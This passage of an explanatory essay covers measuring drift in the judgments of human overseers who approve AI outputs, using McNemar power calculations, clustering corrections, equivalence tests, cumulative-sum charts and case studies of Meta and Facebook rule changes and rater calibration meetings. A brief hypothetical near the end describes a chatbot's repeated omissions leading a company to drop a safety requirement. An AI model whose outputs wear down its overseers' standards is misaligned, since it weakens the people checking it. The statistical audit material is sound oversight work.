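*Power and sample size evaluation for the mcnemar test* compares several rival formulas, which differ mainly in how they estimate the variance.

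| Net shift | Pairs needed if 10% of verdicts flip | Pairs needed if 25% flip |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 77 | 194 |
| 5 points | 312 | 783 |
| 2 points | about 1,960 | about 4,900 |

Detecting a shift half as large takes roughly four times as many pairs. With 200 pairs and a 25% flip rate, an auditor would detect a 5-point shift only 29% of the time.

Steadier judges make drift easier to detect, because fewer random flips obscure it. Stata's *power pairedproportions*, a statistical software manual page, gives an example in which voters' support for a party falls from 53% to 43%. With 100 voters, the chance of detecting the fall is 35% if the correlation between their two votes is 0.2, and 87% if it is 0.8.

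A shift shows mainly in borderline cases, though, so filling the snapshot with clear ones would not help. Suppose a tenth of the cases are borderline, with a 25% flip rate, and the rest flip 5% of the time. If the overseer's standard moves by 10 points on the borderline cases and not at all on the others, the overall shift is 1 point and the overall flip rate is 7%. An auditor would need about 5,500 randomly chosen cases to detect the shift, but only 194 if all of them were borderline. Extra borderline cases are therefore worth including, as long as the auditor identifies them by something other than the overseer's first verdict.

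### When a few people judge many cases

The nurse's repeats can show whether her own standard moved, but not whether her colleagues' standards did. To learn about a whole workforce, an auditor might give 40 raters 20 repeats each. The resulting 800 pairs appear to be enough to detect a 5-point shift.

It isn't enough, because pairs from the same rater are not independent. If a rater has become more lenient, most of that rater's flips will go the same way, and the twentieth pair reveals less that is new than the first did. Statisticians call this clustering, and they correct for it by multiplying the required number of pairs by a design effect:

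1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of pairs per rater and ρ is the correlation between changes by the same rater. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with 20 people per group and a correlation of 0.05, for which the correction factor is 1.95. With that factor, the 783 pairs become about 1,530, and the 800 pairs from 40 raters are equivalent to only about 410 independent pairs. The same correction works for yes-or-no outcomes when the groups are of equal size, according to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*.

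When an auditor needs more pairs, adding raters helps much more than giving the same raters more repeats, because more repeats per rater also increase the design effect.

| Raters | Repeats each | Total repeats | Worth in independent pairs | Shift detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 410 | 6.9 points |
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 672 | 5.4 points |
| 40 | 875 | 35,000 | 783 | 5.0 points |
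| 80 | 20 | 1,600 | 821 | 4.9 points |

No matter how many repeats they judge, 40 raters can never be worth more than 40 / 0.05 = 800 independent pairs.

The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption. Naqvi and colleagues report typical values from 0.01 to 0.10, but for students and trainees at the same site, not for repeated verdicts by one rater. With 20 repeats each, that range would raise the number of pairs needed from 783 to between about 930 and 2,270. An auditor can estimate the correlation from the first audit and adjust the size of the second.

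Shared cases can cause the same problem. If all 40 raters judge the same 20 answers, a news story about one drug could change 40 verdicts at once. Giving different raters different parts of the snapshot avoids most of this.

The correction for raters is necessary only for conclusions about people beyond those tested, such as next year's hires. If the same 40 people do all of a company's labeling and the company only wants to know whether their average standard has moved, it can treat them as the whole group. It should still check how much their individual shifts differ. If half of them became 10 points more lenient and half 10 points stricter, the average would show no drift, but the labels would depend much more on who gave them.

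Twenty repeats are far too few to judge an individual. At a 25% flip rate, a rater would flip about five cases, and all five would go the same way by luck one time in 16. Among 40 steady raters with five flips each, two or three would appear to have drifted. The auditor can divide the 5% significance level by the number of raters to reduce these false alarms, but would then need about 410 repeats per rater, instead of 194, to detect a 10-point shift.

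### Why "no significant drift" doesn't mean stable

For scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, the equivalent of the flip rate is the spread of the individual changes. The formula for the number of people, with one repeated case each, is

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² / (average change / standard deviation of the changes)²

In the Duke study of research ideas, the average score of the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points, which Zhang and colleagues report as 0.198 standard deviations. To detect a shift of that size 80% of the time, a study needs

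7.85 / 0.198² ≈ 200 people

Only 63 people took part, and a study of that size would miss a real 0.44-point increase in scientists' generosity about two times out of three. It could reliably detect only shifts of about 0.8 points or more. Even 200 people may be too few, because estimates from small studies are unstable. If the real shift is half as large, a study would need about 800 people. Naqvi and colleagues therefore advise researchers to plan for the smallest difference that would matter in practice.

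With four repeated ideas per person instead of one, about 50 people would have been enough, provided their errors on the different ideas were independent. The extra ideas would have added roughly ten minutes to each survey.

A nonsignificant result can come from a steady standard or from a small sample, so the auditor needs an equivalence test to show that a standard is stable. The auditor first states a tolerance, such as 5 points in either direction, and concludes that the standard is stable only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the net shift lies within it. If the standard has shifted by 5 points or more, the auditor will wrongly call it stable at most about 5% of the time.

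Suppose an overseer judges 200 cases again and changes 25 verdicts to approval and 25 to rejection. The net shift is zero, but its 90% interval runs from −5.8 to 5.8 percentage points, so the result doesn't establish stability within 5 points. To have an 80% chance of establishing that, an auditor would need about 860 independent pairs of judgments if the real shift were zero, and about 1,700 if it were a harmless 2 points.

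Whether a study can show stability depends partly on the tolerance. In the Duke study, the 90% interval for the average shift runs from about −0.03 to 0.91 points. With a tolerance of 1 point, the study would have shown that the group's average leniency was stable, but with a tolerance of half a point it would have been inconclusive. The auditor therefore has to choose the tolerance before seeing the results, based on what a shift would do. If an overseer decides 1,000 cases a day, a 5-percentage-point shift toward approval means 50 more approvals every day. That might be acceptable when the overseer judges the tone of a chatbot's answers, but not when it grants permission to delete files. The tolerance can also be tighter for shifts toward approval, since extra approvals of dangerous actions usually do more harm than extra rejections.

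With a very large sample, a shift can be statistically significant and still be within the tolerance. In that case the standard has changed, but too little to matter for the auditor's purpose.

### Watching for slow drift

An auditor who checks every month will eventually get a false alarm. If standards never change and each month brings a new test at the 5% level on different cases, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

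1 − 0.95¹² ≈ 46%

The auditor can divide the 5% by 12, but then detecting a 5-point shift takes about 1,370 pairs a month instead of 783.

A cumulative-sum chart is better suited to slow drift. Factories use it to catch machines that gradually slip out of adjustment. Each month, the auditor measures the net shift from the first snapshot, subtracts a small allowance for chance, and adds the result to a running total that can't fall below zero. With 200 independent pairs a month and a 25% flip rate, the standard error of a month's net shift is about 3.5 points. A common choice is to set the allowance at half a standard error, here 1.75 points, and raise an alarm when the total passes four standard errors, or 14 points.

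| Month | Net shift toward approval | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 5 | 4.50 |
| 3 | 2 | 4.75 |
| 4 | 6 | 9.00 |
| 5 | 4 | 11.25 |
| 6 | 5 | 14.50 |

None of these months would be significant alone, since a single month's result is significant only if the shift is about 7 points, but the chart raises an alarm in month 6. A second chart detects shifts toward rejection. With these settings, the two charts together raise a false alarm about once every 14 years. If the overseers' standard moves by 3.5 points and stays there, the charts detect the change after about eight months on average. An auditor who tested each month separately, with the same rate of false alarms, would take about 25 months.

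The auditor should use different cases each month, so a year of monitoring needs 2,400 cases. If the auditor reused the same cases, the chart would add any mistakes in their original verdicts to its total every month.

The auditor should compare each round with the first snapshot as well as the most recent one. Suppose overseers become 2 points more lenient every quarter. Detecting the change from one quarter to the next would take about 4,900 pairs, so most audits would miss it each time. After two years, the overseers would be 16 points more lenient than in the first snapshot, and about 75 pairs would be enough to detect the difference. Comparing with the most recent snapshot is still useful for dating a sudden change.

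How often to audit depends on how fast standards move. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, give a formula for a similar problem, which is how often a company should re-evaluate an AI agent whose reliability wanders over time. When sampling error is small, the best interval is

√(2c / (κq))

where c is the cost of one evaluation, q is how quickly uncertainty about the agent grows each week, and κ is how costly that uncertainty is. If the same logic holds for overseers, an audit that costs four times as much should happen half as often. For the agent they studied, which conducts job interviews, an evaluation became uninformative after about five weeks. They warn that this figure is imprecise and depends on a few sudden changes, and nobody should assume that human standards move at the same speed.

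### Shifts in one topic

An average over all cases can hide a large shift in one topic. In Zhang and Esposito's study, three reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews on nine aspects. One reviewer, who joined two months after the start, scored 0.79 standard deviations lower than a colleague overall. The gap was 1.40 on response delays, only 0.13 on the structure of the conversation, and close to zero on whether the video froze. Despite the lower scores, this reviewer flagged fewer critical failures than the colleague. These are differences between two people rather than drift, but they suggest that people can be strict about one thing and lenient about another, so a single correction for strictness would be wrong for most topics.

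Suppose a snapshot covers ten medical topics equally, and overseers become 20 points more lenient about children's doses but don't change on the other nine topics. The overall shift is 2 points, which takes about 4,900 pairs to detect. If the auditor tests each topic separately and divides the 5% significance level by ten, about 80 pairs per topic are enough, or 800 in total. The auditor has to define the topics in advance, because anyone who searches through enough groups of cases will find an apparent shift in one of them by chance.

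The number of significant changes also depends on how strict the correction is. When Zhang and Esposito tested whether the agent itself had changed, five of the nine aspects showed a significant change without a correction, four with a moderate one, and only one with a strict one.

Zhang and Esposito's study also shows why a company might spend part of its labeling budget on repeats. The agent's raw scores barely improved, because a stricter reviewer had joined partway through. Adjusting for the reviewers showed that the agent had improved by about half a standard deviation. The adjustment worked because two reviewers scored recordings from the same batches, but Zhang and Esposito note that if both reviewers drifted in the same way, the drift would look just like a change in the agent. Repeated recordings could distinguish shared drift from a change in the agent.

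### What a labeling budget can buy

If one in twenty of those 2,611 scorings had been a repeat, the company would have had about 130 pairs. With a pass-or-fail verdict and a 25% flip rate, it could have detected a shift of about 12 percentage points, but only for its own three reviewers.

Larger labeling operations can collect enough repeats within days. If 80 raters each judge 100 chatbot answers a day and one in twenty is a repeat, each rater finishes 20 repeats in four working days. The resulting 1,600 pairs are enough to detect a 5-point shift, even after the correction for clustering. At three minutes per answer, the repeats take 80 hours, which would cost $2,400 at an assumed wage of $30 an hour. The first verdicts cost nothing extra because they came from ordinary work.

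The same audit is much harder for engineers who spend an hour reviewing each change that a coding agent proposes. The repeats would take 1,600 hours and cost $160,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. If each engineer did six reviews a day and one in twenty was a repeat, the audit would last more than three months. A company might settle for detecting a 10-point shift, which would take 19 engineers with 20 repeats each and cost about $38,000.

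## What if the facts or the rules changed and not the judge?

With enough repeated cases, an auditor can be confident that an overseer's verdicts have shifted. But the right verdicts may have shifted too, because the facts or the rules changed. An overseer that follows such changes carefully will reverse some verdicts, so a complete lack of reversals may mean it missed the new rules.

### How a set of cases goes out of date

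Social media companies provide some of the clearest examples, because they publish many of their rules and revise them often. Their moderators decide whether a post stays up, much as overseers decide whether to approve an AI system's output.

Facts, or at least what experts are willing to say about them, can change. In February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that claimed COVID-19 was man-made, and it stopped in May.

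Words and symbols change meaning. The flag South Africa used from 1928 to 1994 was once simply the country's flag. In April 2025 the Oversight Board, an outside body that Meta set up to review its decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, ruled on two posts that displayed it. According to the Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms*, all the members saw the flag as a symbol of apartheid, but most voted to leave the posts up. The same announcement describes a drag artist's video that Meta had removed over a banned slur, although the artist was using the word self-referentially, which the rules allow.

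Norms also change. American psychiatrists classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973. Someone judging the sentence "gay people are mentally ill" might have taken it for a medical statement in 1970 and an insult in 1980.

Cases can also leak or become familiar. The Oversight Board published its reasoning on two videos about transgender people in April 2025, so a moderator who sees either video now may already know the official answer. The risk is greater for AI overseers because their training data may contain published cases. Leaked solutions were one of OpenAI's reasons for abandoning SWE-bench Verified in 2026.

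Even a secret set may stop resembling current work. In September 2026 the Oversight Board overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake of a British local politician (*AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*). A set of posts from 2018 would contain almost nothing like it. Netflix has a milder version of the problem. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI model that checks short explanations of why a viewer might like a title. New shows arrive constantly, so during tests Netflix added about 300 newly rated explanations a week to the set it uses to check the model.

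### Facebook's reversal on the man-made virus

Facebook documented both of its 2021 decisions on one page, *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, which it first published in April 2020 and kept updating. The page is by Rosen (2020), then the company's vice president for integrity.

On February 8, 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and others, Facebook expanded its list of false health claims that moderators should remove. It added the claims that vaccines cause autism and that COVID-19 is man-made, among others, and called both debunked. Facebook began enforcing the new list immediately and could remove accounts that kept sharing such claims. On May 26, 107 days later, it took the man-made claim off the list, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin and the advice of public health experts. President Biden had just ordered aides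 to look into the question (Reuters, *Facebook no longer banning posts calling coronavirus 'man-made'*, 2021).

A moderator who followed the list throughout would therefore have left a post with this claim up in January, removed it in March and left it up again in June. An audit that compared March with June would find a complete reversal, while one that compared January with June would find no change.

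Nobody established the virus's origin during those 107 days. The verdict depended on how sure the experts were, and that had changed. A moderator who privately thought in March that the question was open would have removed the post anyway and would not have changed their mind in June, so their verdicts would reflect only the rule.

### Meta's rewrite of January 2025

Meta, Facebook's parent company, made a much broader change on January 7, 2025, when it rewrote its hate speech policy and renamed it Hateful Conduct. The new text still prohibits slurs, Holocaust denial and comparisons of people to insects. But Meta deleted a rule against denying that a protected group exists, and it added permission to call people mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. The change log of Meta's *Hateful Conduct* shows the deletions and additions.

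The Oversight Board responded on April 23 by deciding 11 cases and making 17 recommendations. It criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and for publishing nothing about whether it had first studied their effects on human rights. It also asked Meta to examine how the changes might harm gay and transgender people, to report on this every six months, and to remove the word "transgenderism" from the policy because the term isn't neutral. Meta replied in June that it had assessed the risks beforehand and would consider the recommendations, according to its page *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2024), which it updates as a case proceeds. Meta was still considering the wording change in March 2026, and "transgenderism" was still in the policy in November.

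People also disagree about the effects of the rewrite. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta denies that its changes fueled a rise in antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. Such a count is useful only if it uses the same definition for both years.

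Moderators' removal rates are even harder to interpret. In January 2025 Meta also began to rely more on user reports and less on its own searches for violations, which changed the mix of posts that moderators see. In 2026 it started using more advanced AI systems in enforcement, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If moderators removed a smaller share of posts in 2026 than in 2024, the cause could be a change in the rule, the mix of posts, the AI systems or the moderators.

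### The same posts before and after the rewrite

Repeating the same cases controls for changes in the mix of posts, but not for changes in the rule. The table gives the verdicts of a moderator who applies Meta's rules perfectly on both dates.

| Post | Before January 7, 2025 | After |
|---|---|---|
| "Gay people are mentally ill" | Remove | Leave up |
| "Catholics are mentally ill" | Remove | Remove |
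| "Keep transgender women out of women's bathrooms" | Remove, unless a specialist team allows it | Leave up |
| "Keep transgender girls out of girls' sports" | Leave up | Leave up |

Before the rewrite, the rules banned calling people "mentally ill" because of their religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or other protected characteristic. The new rules allow it only on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, so the verdict changes for the post about gay people but not for the one about Catholics.

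In an audit of 100 posts, 25 of each kind, this moderator would flip 50 verdicts, all toward leaving the post up. That would be overwhelming evidence of a shift under McNemar's test, and the shift would be real. But the company should instead worry about a moderator who flips no verdicts, because that moderator is still enforcing the old rule.

### Storing the rule with each verdict

An auditor can tell a changed rule from a changed judge only by knowing which rule applied to each verdict. The record should contain the rule's full text, the date it took effect, the training examples and any unpublished guidance. Outsiders can help with the public part. Open Terms Archive, which keeps dated copies of companies' terms, recorded the January changes in *Meta removes many hate speech protections* (Schneider, 2025).

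The public text alone can be misleading, though. Meta's internal guidance told moderators to allow calls to exclude transgender girls from girls' sports before the published policy did, as the Oversight Board's *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025) explains. What changed in January 2025 was the handling of posts about bathrooms, which previously only a specialist team could allow and which all moderators now leave up by default. An auditor who had only the two published versions would expect decisions on the sports posts to change and might suspect a moderator whose decisions stayed the same.

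The record should also include the reason for each verdict. One of the Board's cases concerned a video of a transgender girl winning a race, with a caption calling her a boy. Some members thought it broke the old hate speech policy but not the new one. Some also thought it broke a separate rule against bullying, which applied on both dates. A member who held both views would vote to remove the video under either set of rules, so the verdict alone would not show that one of the two reasons had disappeared.

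### Judging the same cases under both rules

The most informative check is to have current overseers judge the old cases twice, once under each rule. The total change then splits into two parts:

(new rule now − old rule then) = (new rule now − old rule now) + (old rule now − old rule then)

Judging the same cases again under both rules separates the effect of the new rule, as current overseers apply it, from drift. Suppose moderators removed 120 of 200 posts (60%) in December 2024. A year later, they remove 80 of the same posts (40%) under the new rule and 104 (52%) under the old one. Of the 20-point fall, the rule accounts for the 12 points between 52% and 40%, and drift accounts for the 8 points between 60% and 52%. If 20% of the later verdicts under the old rule differ from the original ones, the margin of error on the drift is about 6 points, so the drift is probably real but could be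 quite small.

The Oversight Board did something similar with the race video and a second one, in which a woman confronts a transgender woman in a university bathroom. Meta applies its current rules to everything on its platforms, whatever the date of posting, so the Board considers both the rules at the time of posting and the current ones. All members agreed that neither post broke the new hateful conduct policy. Most thought that neither had broken the old one, since neither explicitly called for anyone's exclusion, but a minority thought that both had. The policy change therefore reversed only the minority's verdicts. If the two groups had been moderators, the majority would have seemed steady over the year and the minority would have seemed to become much more lenient, although everyone was applying the rules as they understood them.

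The Board's method would not suit an audit as it stands, because its members discussed the posts together and knew which rule was which. Someone who applies two rules to a post in one sitting may also look for a difference. A better audit would give each overseer half of the cases under the old rule and the other half under the new one, in separate sessions, and swap the halves for other overseers.

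Overseers may also have forgotten the old rule. If the auditor retrains them on it with the original examples, the training may remove the drift that the audit is supposed to measure, as happens when NAEP trains scorers before trend scoring. If the auditor gives them only the old text, mistakes they make because they half remember the rule may look like drift.

This dilemma does not arise for cases that the change did not affect, because overseers can judge them under the current rule. In the example, those are the posts about Catholics. If moderators removed 95% of such posts in 2024 and 80% in 2025, the new wording does not explain the drop. The moderators may have concluded from the rewrite that the company wanted fewer removals in general, but that would still be drift, since the company never told them to allow these posts.

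### Tagging cases by the facts they depend on

Rules have dates, but facts often change without an announcement, so an auditor can prepare by tagging each case with the facts its verdict depends on. A chatbot's answer about a painkiller might have the tag "maximum daily dose, label of January 2026". When the label changes, the auditor searches for the tag and analyzes those cases separately. For Facebook's list, a tag such as "origin of the virus" would have picked out the posts whose verdicts should have changed in May 2021, while a post about vaccines and autism should have kept its verdict.

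The auditor has to assign the tags before the second round of verdicts, because afterward an auditor can find some new fact to excuse almost any flip. If many overseers still reverse a case in the same direction, they may be responding to a new fact that the auditor missed. Someone who doesn't know which cases flipped can then check that case along with several that didn't flip. If the checker finds relevant new facts just as often in the stable cases, new facts are a poor explanation for the flips.

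Changes in values are harder to track than changes in facts. An auditor can note that a verdict depends on what counts as respectful, but there is no equivalent of an updated drug label to show when that standard has changed.

### Replacing cases with an overlap

Eventually so many cases are out of date that the auditor needs new ones. Replacing them all at once breaks the comparison, as happened with NAEP's writing results when the test moved to computers in 2011. The check of scorers against earlier scoring also stopped that year, according to NCES's table *Reliability Statistics for Items Rescored for Current-Year Rater Consistency*. NCES then withheld the 2017 writing results because other factors might have distorted them. The table therefore shows a writing series that ends in 2007 and a separate result for 2011.

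When NAEP moved its mathematics and reading tests to digital devices in 2017, it still gave some students the paper version. This let it estimate the effect of the device and keep scores comparable with earlier years.

An auditor can do the same with cases. Suppose set A dates from 2025 and the auditor wants to switch to set B. In 2026, overseers judge both sets. Set A then measures drift from 2025 to 2026, and in 2027 set B measures drift from 2026 to 2027. Adding the two gives the drift over both years.

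Errors accumulate in such a chain. With 200 independent cases per link and a 25% flip rate, each link has a standard error of about 3.5 points. After four links, the standard error is

3.5 × √4 = 7 points

and the margin of error is about 14 points, compared with 7 for a direct comparison with the first snapshot. So it is better to replace perhaps a quarter of the cases each year, and to keep a core of old cases whose facts and rules have not changed. The drawback is that such a core consists of unusually timeless cases, and overseers may drift more on the topical ones.

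### How updating can erase the evidence

Careless updating can remove the cases that reveal drift. In the nurse's audit, the auditor might decide that the 40 cases with changed verdicts were ambiguous or outdated and replace them. The remaining 160 cases would show no changes, and the 40 new ones would have only December verdicts. The next audit would start from her more lenient standard, and the 10-point shift would disappear from the comparison. Replacing her January verdicts with the December ones would have the same effect.

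Someone who hasn't seen the second verdicts should therefore choose which cases to retire. The auditor should archive those cases with their original verdicts, the rule, and the reason for retiring them. Giving overseers a few retired cases each year would show whether each reason was sound.

Even without such mistakes, new cases can come to far outnumber the old ones. Netflix's set held about 900 explanations when the online experiments began. If the company kept adding 300 a week for a year and discarded none, the original 900 would make up only about 5% of the set, and a shift confined to them would barely affect the average.

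A change of guidelines can completely hide a shift in judgments. At Netflix, human raters and the AI model work from the same guidelines, so a revision changes the standard for both. If a revision allowed explanations that raters used to reject as confusing, the raters and the model would both begin to accept them. The agreement between them, which Kong and colleagues use to detect drift, could stay as high as before. To see the change, Netflix would have to judge some old explanations under the old guidelines. It does keep the AI model's previous instructions, in case it needs to go back to them.

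### When the new rule is the problem

Separating the effect of a rule from drift doesn't show that the rule is sound. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, cited "recent elections" as a reason for the January 2025 changes, as Fortune (2025) reported, and a critic in the same article called them "a tactic to earn favor". The reason stated in the policy is to leave room for political and religious debate. These explanations are compatible, and a rule adopted under pressure can still be better than the old one. Facebook's 2021 reversal also coincided with a change in the political climate, but it was reasonable to stop calling an open question debunked. If pressure did change the rule, though, moderators who apply it faithfully pass on the effects of that pressure, and an audit that adjusts for the rule will find nothing wrong with their judgment.

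One remedy is to judge some cases by a standard the company does not control. The Oversight Board also considers international human rights law, which Meta's rewrite did not affect. In the cases about the apartheid-era flag, the Board found that the posts broke Meta's rule on hateful ideologies, but a majority thought human rights standards favored leaving them up. An outside standard doesn't guarantee agreement, however. The Board's members also split over whether human rights law required Meta to remove the two videos about transgender people.

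An AI system can influence the rules too. When the AI model at Netflix disagrees too much with human raters, another AI model proposes new instructions for it, and people review them before use. The influence could also be less direct. Suppose a company requires every medical answer to recommend seeing a doctor, and its chatbot keeps leaving the recommendation out. After rejecting thousands of otherwise good answers, the nurse and her colleagues complain, and the company drops the requirement. The company may have sensibly corrected a fussy rule, or it may have lowered its standard to fit what the chatbot produces. Either way, the nurse's new approvals are correct under the new rule. To tell which happened, an auditor would need to know why the company dropped the requirement, and whether patients who didn't get the recommendation came to harm.

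## Do meetings that bring raters into agreement hide drift?

Meetings that bring raters into agreement can hide drift. A meeting just before an audit can pull raters back to their old standard, so the audit finds no drift even though they used a different standard for months. A meeting can also move the whole team to a new standard, which raises agreement while moving verdicts away from the earlier ones. But many meetings only clarify guidelines, and that raises agreement too.

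### What happens in a calibration meeting

*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of advice from AI models, describes a typical procedure. Before the main work begins, two raters separately score the same 10 responses on scales from 0 to 3, in a round on which they aren't graded. They compare their scores and discuss every gap of two points or more. Then they agree on how to interpret recurring ambiguities and look for habits such as always scoring one quality too low.

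Longer projects repeat the cycle and amend the guidelines each time. In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (2025), two annotators sorted the messages of people seeking emotional support into nine categories. In each of four rounds, they labeled 10 new dialogues independently, then met to review their disagreements and update the guidelines. Kappa was 0.50, 0.43, 0.64 and 0.67 in successive rounds. It was 0.64 when they independently labeled the full set of 200 dialogues, so the agreement carried over to dialogues they had never discussed.

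Some teams also meet partway through. *The GDN-CC Dataset* (2026) describes how annotators of a French public consultation met after a third of the work to discuss cases that two of them had divided very differently. A measure of disagreement about the boundaries fell from 0.10 to 0.08. The paper attributes the drop to the meeting, though the annotators had also had more practice by then.

Agreement on the discussed cases is much weaker evidence. For *DeliChess* (2026), a collection of group conversations about chess puzzles, 12 trainees labeled 34 utterances, then saw the reference labels and revised their own. Their agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. The paper rightly warns against treating the higher figure as a measure of independent reliability, since it measures how people respond to seeing the answers.

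### How a whole team can move together

Suppose three nurses approve 60%, 70% and 80% of the same chatbot answers. The most lenient nurse is also the most senior, and after a meeting all three approve the same 80%. Average approval has risen by 10 points, but a dashboard that tracks only agreement would show this as an improvement.

The nurses have also stopped checking one another. If each of three raters has a separate 20% chance of misjudging a case with two possible verdicts, the majority is wrong with probability

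3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

If two of the three raters instead adopt the verdict of the third, who is no more accurate than they are, the majority is wrong 20% of the time, and the share of unanimous verdicts rises from 52% to 100%. If all three later reverse a verdict, an auditor may be seeing only one person's change of mind, so the correction for clustering should treat the team as the cluster.

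Evidence from grant review suggests that this happens to experts too. In *'Your comments are meaner than your score'*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) into four panels that scored proposals from the same pool of 25. Three reviewers on a panel scored each proposal before the meeting and again after the discussion, on a nine-point scale where 1 is best. The gap between the highest and lowest of the three scores shrank from about 1.9 points to 0.9.

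The panels did not move closer to one another, however. On the 12 proposals that at least two panels discussed, the gap between the panels' average scores grew from 0.7 points to 1.3, just short of significance at the 5% level. Averaging three reviewers' scores cancels some of their individual quirks, but this works less well once the reviewers have influenced one another.

Pier and colleagues also report that agreement between panels, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell from 0.23 before discussion to −0.05 after. But only the first figure includes weaker proposals that the panels never discussed. Without those proposals, agreement between panels was about zero both before and after, so discussion seems to have produced consensus within each panel without making the panels more reliable.

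Two panels started with the same average score, 3.0, for one proposal. In one panel, all three reviewers moved to a 4. The chair then remarked that this was a very good score for a proposal with such serious problems, and all three changed to a 5. The other panel's final average was still 3.0.

Other panelists also tend to anchor their scores to the ones that the assigned reviewers announce, according to *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019). Labeling projects can allow similar influence. In *STaR-DRO* (2026), senior investigators led the meetings that settled disagreements over messages between patients and health care providers, and the outcome became the final label. Their expertise is a good reason to let them lead, but if their standard drifts, the final labels will drift too.

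Discussion sometimes has little effect. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves only 10 to 13% of proposals across the funding line. In the European program that *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* examines, reviewers already largely agreed before they met, which left little for the meetings to change.

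### Agreement that rises for other reasons

A rise in agreement doesn't prove that the raters conferred. For *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025), three annotators rated 1,000 Estonian texts from 0 (fully objective) to 100 (fully subjective). Four months later, two of them rated 250 of the texts again. Each annotator's new scores correlated more strongly with the other's new scores (0.678) than with their own old ones (0.579 and 0.419).

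The rise in agreement more likely comes from how the researchers chose the texts than from the two annotators replacing their old standards with a shared one. The paper reports no meeting or discussion between the rounds, and the interviews took place only after the second round. The researchers picked 220 of the 250 texts because one annotator's score had been more than 50 points from the average of the other two. Scores this unusual tend to be less extreme the second time, an effect called regression to the mean. The pair's correlation on all 1,000 texts had been 0.627 in the first round, so 0.678 is roughly a return to normal. The unusual first scores also explain why the annotators' second scores matched their own first scores so poorly.

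Regression to the mean doesn't explain everything. A fourth annotator, whose scores had played no part in choosing the texts, had agreement of only 0.420 and 0.403 with the pair's second scores. If regression were the full explanation, these figures should have been closer to 0.65, roughly her agreement with the original annotators on the full set. The pair may have developed a shared tendency in their scoring, perhaps because both were rating a batch made up mostly of contentious texts.

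Calibration meetings have the same selection problem, because raters usually discuss the cases on which they disagreed most. Their agreement on those cases would probably improve if they rated them again, even without discussing them.

Feedback may also bring raters together without a discussion of cases. Hoskens and Wilson (2001), in *Real-time feedback on rater drift in constructed-response items*, estimated how severely raters scored an essay in California's Golden State Examination over five successive periods. They gave the results to table leaders, who interpreted them for the raters at their tables. The raters drifted toward the mean, but a planned comparison failed to isolate the effect of the feedback, so the feedback may not have been the cause.

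Hartwell and Campion, in *Getting on the Same Page*, found something similar in more than 20,000 job interviews. Lenient and severe interviewers moved toward the average after learning how their ratings compared with it. Some of this may also be regression to the mean. Either way, the average is a poor reference point for an audit, because if half of a team becomes more lenient, feedback about the average will make the other half more lenient too.

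Changing the scoring procedure can raise or lower agreement. In 2002, scorers of difficult questions in NAEP's writing test commonly worked in pairs or groups and discussed each student's answer. By 2007 every scorer worked alone, and NCES's *Writing Interrater Agreement* gives such changes in procedure as the main reason the agreement figures for the two years differ. Average exact agreement fell from about 70% to 65% on the fourteen grade 12 questions that appear in both NCES's *Range of response codes, percentage exact agreement, and intraclass correlation* for 2002 and its equivalent table for 2007.

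When NCES had scorers rescore 14 older grade 8 questions, agreement was 71% in 2002 and 54% in its 2007 table. The 2007 scorers may have been just as good individually, with agreement lower because group scoring had ended, since discussion can catch slips that a person working alone would make. The tables don't specify whether they compare two current scorers or a current scorer with the original one. If they compare a current scorer with the original one, the end of group scoring could easily be mistaken for drift.

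### When an AI system supplies the common answer

Raters who never talk to each other can still converge if they all see the same AI suggestion. In *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues, 2025), 18 volunteers divided videos into segments and marked each segment as normal or abnormal, where abnormal meant a crime, an accident or a catastrophe. Each volunteer labeled five videos from scratch and five for which an AI system had already proposed segments. Six people labeled each of the 30 videos, three with the suggestions and three without.

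Agreement was 0.62 among people without AI suggestions and 0.67 among people with them, on a measure where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The suggestions also cut the average time per video from 190 seconds to 146. Gutiérrez and colleagues conclude that the AI system helped people find clearer boundaries and did not pull their labels toward its own errors. Their evidence is that people with and without suggestions matched the consensus for each video about equally well (0.64 and 0.63).

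That comparison can't rule out drift, because the consensus includes the labels of the people who saw the suggestions. For example, the AI system might wrongly lead all three of them to label a robbery as normal, while two of the three people without suggestions label it as abnormal and one labels it as normal. The consensus would then be "normal" by four votes to two, and the three misled people would match it perfectly. A better baseline would use only the labels of people who saw no suggestions, or those of experts who had never seen the AI system's output.

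### In defense of the meetings

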